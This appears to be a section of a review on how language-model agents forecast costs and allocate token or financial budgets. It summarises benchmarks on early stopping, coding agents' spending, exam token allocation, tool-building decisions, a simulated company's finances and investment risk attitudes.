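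The added errors were independent, so optimistic estimates for some subtasks offset pessimistic ones for others. An error that all the estimates share could be worse. If every success rate is really 20% but the planner's estimate is 40%, it will calculate a 92% chance of success from five samples, when the true chance is 67%. Such errors are likely if the agent makes its own forecasts, since the models Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated how many tokens they still needed.

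## How well do language-model agents allocate budgets themselves?

The methods in the previous section mostly have a program split the budget and a language model do the work. When the model splits the budget itself, it can do poorly because its estimates are wrong, because its allocation rule is poor, or because it fails to apply a sound rule that it follows in other settings. More data would help only with the estimates.

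### Forecasting the remaining cost

Lin and colleagues found that models usually underestimated how many tokens they still needed. After every turn of a recorded run, the model had to give a lower and an upper limit for the resources it still needed, or declare the task impossible. The four environments were Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Search-R1 (questions that take several searches), SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software) and Warehouse (managing stock within limits on money, time and space).

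On successful runs, the models' intervals rarely contained the true remaining resource use. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 50% on Warehouse, and Qwen3-235B did worst, at 0% on Search-R1. Being good at a task didn't make a model good at forecasting its resource use. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but its intervals contained the true value 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the models with a simple rule that multiplies the average use per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models usually beat this rule when forecasting storage space, but often didn't when forecasting money.

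The models were especially optimistic about runs that were going to fail. This uneven bias can distort how an agent splits a fixed budget, whereas an equal bias across tasks would not. After using 60% of the budget on a failing run, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Because of this estimation error, an agent with these forecasts will keep spending on a failing task when it should switch to another.

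Training helped, but unevenly. On Sokoban, the intervals of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained the true token count 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. The same model's coverage after training was 57% on Search-R1, 79% on Warehouse and 0% on SWE-bench, although Lin and colleagues present 47% as the limit of what training achieved. Wide intervals can also make estimates look better than they are. Training the model to give intervals 1,000 tokens wide raised coverage on Sokoban above 90%, but a whole Sokoban run may use only 2,500 tokens.

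The model learned more easily to predict whether a run would succeed. Its accuracy on Sokoban rose from 25.5% to about 90%, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that it already had the ability and needed only the right output format. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs failed, because if most did, a model that always answered "impossible" would also score well. The training was also largely task-specific. Models trained on one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their original score when tested on another.

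### Deciding when to stop

Even poor forecasts can be useful if the agent acts on them. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model declared its task impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
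| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The last column counts forecasts, and a successful run produces several of them. The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings look large for models that notice failure late, probably because the figures pool tokens across environments, so a few long runs can outweigh many short ones. Early stopping saved the most on Warehouse and SWE-bench and almost nothing on Search-R1. The savings also don't count the tokens used to ask for a forecast after every turn.

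Stopping early is usually worthwhile for an agent with more tasks waiting. Suppose it attempts 100 tasks at 20,000 tokens each and half of them succeed, so it uses 40,000 tokens per success. Saving 28% of the tokens on the failed runs frees 280,000 tokens, enough for about seven more successes. In the worst reported case, it would lose only 4.2 successes by stopping early. If 80% of the tasks succeeded, the gain and the loss would be about equal.

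Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* examined whether coding agents pay attention to a budget. Ramp sells software for managing business spending, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that spending controls belong outside the agent. Its main test used GPT-5.4 to repair software on SWE-bench Verified with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. Ramp added a running count of tokens used and left to the agent's prompt, with a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and average spending barely changed. When Ramp gave the agent a tool for requesting more tokens, the agent never used it in more than 5,000 turns.

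Ramp then forced the agent to choose between continuing and stopping when it reached the limit. It chose to continue 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both choices neutrally. A sound rule would depend on the state of the work rather than the prompt's wording. But the agent had little reason to stop, since it was instructed to finish the task and gained nothing from unused tokens.

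Ramp ran another experiment that separates estimates from rules more clearly. It took 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. A separate model, the controller, saw the task and a summary of the work so far, then approved or denied more tokens. Approval earned 1 point if the run then succeeded and 0 if it failed, while denial always earned half a point, so the best rule is to approve when the chance of success is above 50%. The table shows how often each controller made the right decision.

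| Controller | Own judgement | Told the task's chance of success | Given correct advice | Given wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 100% | 90% | 34% |

When given the probability, every controller applied the rule perfectly, so their errors came from their estimates of it. Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly beat guessing, given a standard error of about 5 points over 100 decisions. Lin and colleagues' models had similar trouble predicting success on SWE-bench. Their scores, which combine precision and recall over both outcomes, ranged from 35% to 58%, while coin flips would score about 45% to 50%.

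Ramp writes that four of the six controllers approved in almost every case, but its accuracy figures imply that those four approved only 53% to 59% of the requests. The evidence is stronger for weak judgement than for a bias towards spending.

The advice came from an unnamed "colleague", and most controllers followed it. A controller that is right 56% of the time should defer to anyone more accurate, but it has no way to check the advice, so a wrong recommendation leads to a wrong decision.

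### One budget for a whole exam

An agent with several tasks also has to decide which to attempt. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at once and could work in any order, but all its reasoning had to fit within one token budget. The seven models were two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Each model took 50 exams of each length.

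The researchers split each reasoning record by question and counted the tokens spent on each question. The table shows how those counts correlated with other factors.

| Relationship, averaged over models | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
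| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and had little budget left for the later ones. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. Of the 20 questions, DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about five and spent no tokens on 69%.

Working in order does no harm if every question carries the same points and the model can't tell which ones are easy. Finishing one question before starting the next also makes sense when a half-finished answer earns nothing. Ignoring the points when their values differ is a clearer mistake. In one version of the exam, Fan and colleagues gave each question a random value from 1 to 15. A model with enough tokens for five of 20 equally hard questions would earn 40 points on average by answering the first five,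 and about 67 by answering the five most valuable.

The prompt gave the point values, so the models didn't have to estimate them, and ignoring them shows a poor allocation rule. It is less clear why the models didn't skip hard questions, because deciding which to skip also requires estimating how many tokens each question needs. Harder questions got more tokens, but this may not reflect a budgeting decision, since a model that works until it finds an answer will use more tokens on them anyway.

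When told to plan their budget, the models spread their tokens over more questions but still didn't favour the valuable or easier ones. Fan and colleagues found the same dependence on position with questions about code.

### When is a tool worth building?

*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studied a decision that can benefit many later tasks. An agent meets 60 numerical problems one at a time, drawn from eight types, and may write at most three scripts, each of which solves the current problem and every later one of the same type. Three of the types make up 28% of the problems each, and the other five make up 3% each. The agent knows there are eight types but not which are common.

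If the agent writes a script the first time it sees a type, it may waste one of its three chances on a rare one. Waiting for a second appearance gives up one problem but provides evidence that the type recurs. Wang and Xu presented the same 24 sequences in four forms. In the simplest, the agent saw coloured balls and could keep up to three colours. In the next, it saw the real problems but only had to claim a type. In the third, it had to include code with each claim, although the score didn't depend on whether the code worked. In the full version, it had to write working scripts. The table shows the share of choices that each model made at a type's first appearance.

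| Model | Balls | Problems, no code | Code required but not scored | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The contrast between the ball and script tasks is the best evidence in these studies that a model can have a sound rule and fail to apply it. In the ball task, Opus 4.8 explained that it was still gathering information. In the script task, it started writing a script for the first problem and didn't consider its remaining budget until little was left. The sequences were identical, so the models should have estimated frequencies the same way in both tasks.

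How much an agent loses by choosing early depends on the sequences, though. Wang and Xu calculate that if every pattern of frequencies were equally likely, waiting for a type to appear a second time would solve 37.0 problems on average, and choosing at first sight would solve 36.7. The difference is small because common types tend to appear early, so the first types an agent sees are often worth a script. On the benchmark's own sequences, where a rare type always appears among the first three problems, waiting solves 43.0 and choosing at first sight solves 34.6. An agent working from the prompt alone couldn't know that waiting would help this much. The table is therefore stronger evidence that agents behave inconsistently than that they make a serious error.

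Wang and Xu suggest, but didn't test, that models learn this habit from training on unrelated coding problems, where a script has no value once its problem is solved. The step that added code also changed the instructions and the format of the agent's replies, so the code may not be the only cause. Both GPT models ran without extended reasoning and might have done better with it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the most recent models in the studies described here, but both already have successors, which may behave differently.

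Training on the simple version didn't solve the problem. Wang and Xu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the ball game with reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. The share of choices it made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, and its score rose from 74.8% to 79.6% of the best possible. But when the same model had to claim types of numerical problems, its score fell from 49.2% before training to 34.8% after. Wang and Xu propose, but have not tested, having one agent decide when a script is worth writing and another write it, so that the first agent could work in a setting where models did wait.

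### Running a simulated company

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put eleven models in charge of the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent can close the books to get accurate accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. It can also use up to 20 tools a month to check cash, records, market conditions and forecasts. New money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the last year's revenue plus the remaining cash, minus a small penalty for each tool used.

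Two finance professionals played the same simulation. The table compares them with some of the models.

| | Runs that survived | Average score | Months closing the books | Months seeking money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 100% | $152.2 million | 94% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8 million | 28% | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2 million | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1 million | 10% | 7% |
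| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0 million | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0 | 1% | Less than 1% |

Han and colleagues report that 16% of the models' runs survived, although the eleven survival rates in their results average 19%. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The early months showed few signs of trouble. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months, yet its cash rose from $15 million to a peak of about $39 million before running out after an average of 43 months.

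The models differed most from the professionals in how rarely they updated their accounts. Closing the books takes up the month's action but has no other stated downside, so an agent that doesn't need money has little reason to do nothing. Yet the models did nothing in 81% of months on average, compared with 2% for the professionals. Gathering information so rarely leaves an agent with poor estimates. Qwen3.5-397B used forecasting tools throughout but never closed the books. It formed an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records and delayed fundraising until its cash was nearly gone. The simulation can't show how much of the loss came from outdated estimates and how much from acting too late on what the agent already knew.

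Han and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't predict performance, because the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored almost five times as much as the 397-billion-parameter version. The smaller model survived four of its five runs, and the larger one survived one of five. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a survival gap at least that large about one time in five. The results don't suggest that larger models do better, but they are too few to show that size is irrelevant. The average scores depend mainly on survival. GLM-5's only surviving run must have scored about $146 million, close to the professionals' average, while the small Qwen model's four surviving runs averaged about $98 million.

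The human baseline is also small, consisting of two professionals who followed different plans. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that one raised about $110 million, all by selling shares, and the other about $304 million, half of it as debt. Both had current accounts and built up a large cash reserve before the downturn.

### Volatile options and uncertain ones

An earlier section showed that an allocation rule can give too little to an option just because the agent has little evidence about it. Two studies of investment choices don't show whether language models do this, because neither separates the effect of having little evidence from the effect of outcomes that vary a lot.

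*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the investment task, each participant saw 60 steps of price history for three assets with low, medium and high volatility, rated the market's risk from 0 to 100, and then divided their money among the assets. The other tasks were steering a drone in wind and deciding how urgently patients needed care. Sun and colleagues measured how cautiously each participant acted at a given level of perceived risk.

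The models clustered near the human average in caution, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. Five of the six models ranked in nearly the same order of caution across the three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

Models may be right to be cautious in the investment task. The description of the simulated market gives a single expected return, 0.08% per step. If it applies to all three assets, the volatile asset has no higher typical growth to make up for its risk. The study's results also don't distinguish between avoiding an asset because its price swings and avoiding it because its average return is hard to estimate. The most volatile asset has both larger swings and a less certain average. With 60 observations of each asset in a calm market, the standard error of its average return is about 0.21% per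 step, compared with 0.08% for the least volatile asset.

*Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested language models on 9,500 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives some assets, a past period and an objective, and offers four portfolios, one of which is best for that objective. The models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

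| Objective | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | 91.7% | 67.9% | 46.8% |
| Highest return | 68.4% | 79.3% | 28.5% |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | 10.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so scores as low as 1% on the Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) mean that the models favoured wrong answers. Cho and Kim attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing return, volatility and correlation together, but difficulty alone would only lower a score to 25%. The models may have used a simpler rule that usually leads to one of the wrong portfolios. Gemini, for example, often chose a portfolio with a higher return than the correct one. Poor estimates could also contribute, because the models apparently have to recall how the assets performed.

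This benchmark doesn't test how models treat uncertain options either. The correct portfolio is the one that did best on past data, so the scoring treats every value as known. A model that gave less to an asset because its past average might be misleading would lose points.

A direct test would offer two options with the same estimated value and the same variation in results, one with a long record and the other with a short one. It would also vary how often the agent gets to choose, since a short record justifies extra trials only if the agent can use the results later. Wang and Xu's results come closest to such a test. When the models had to write scripts, they committed to types they had seen only once, which suggests the opposite problem.
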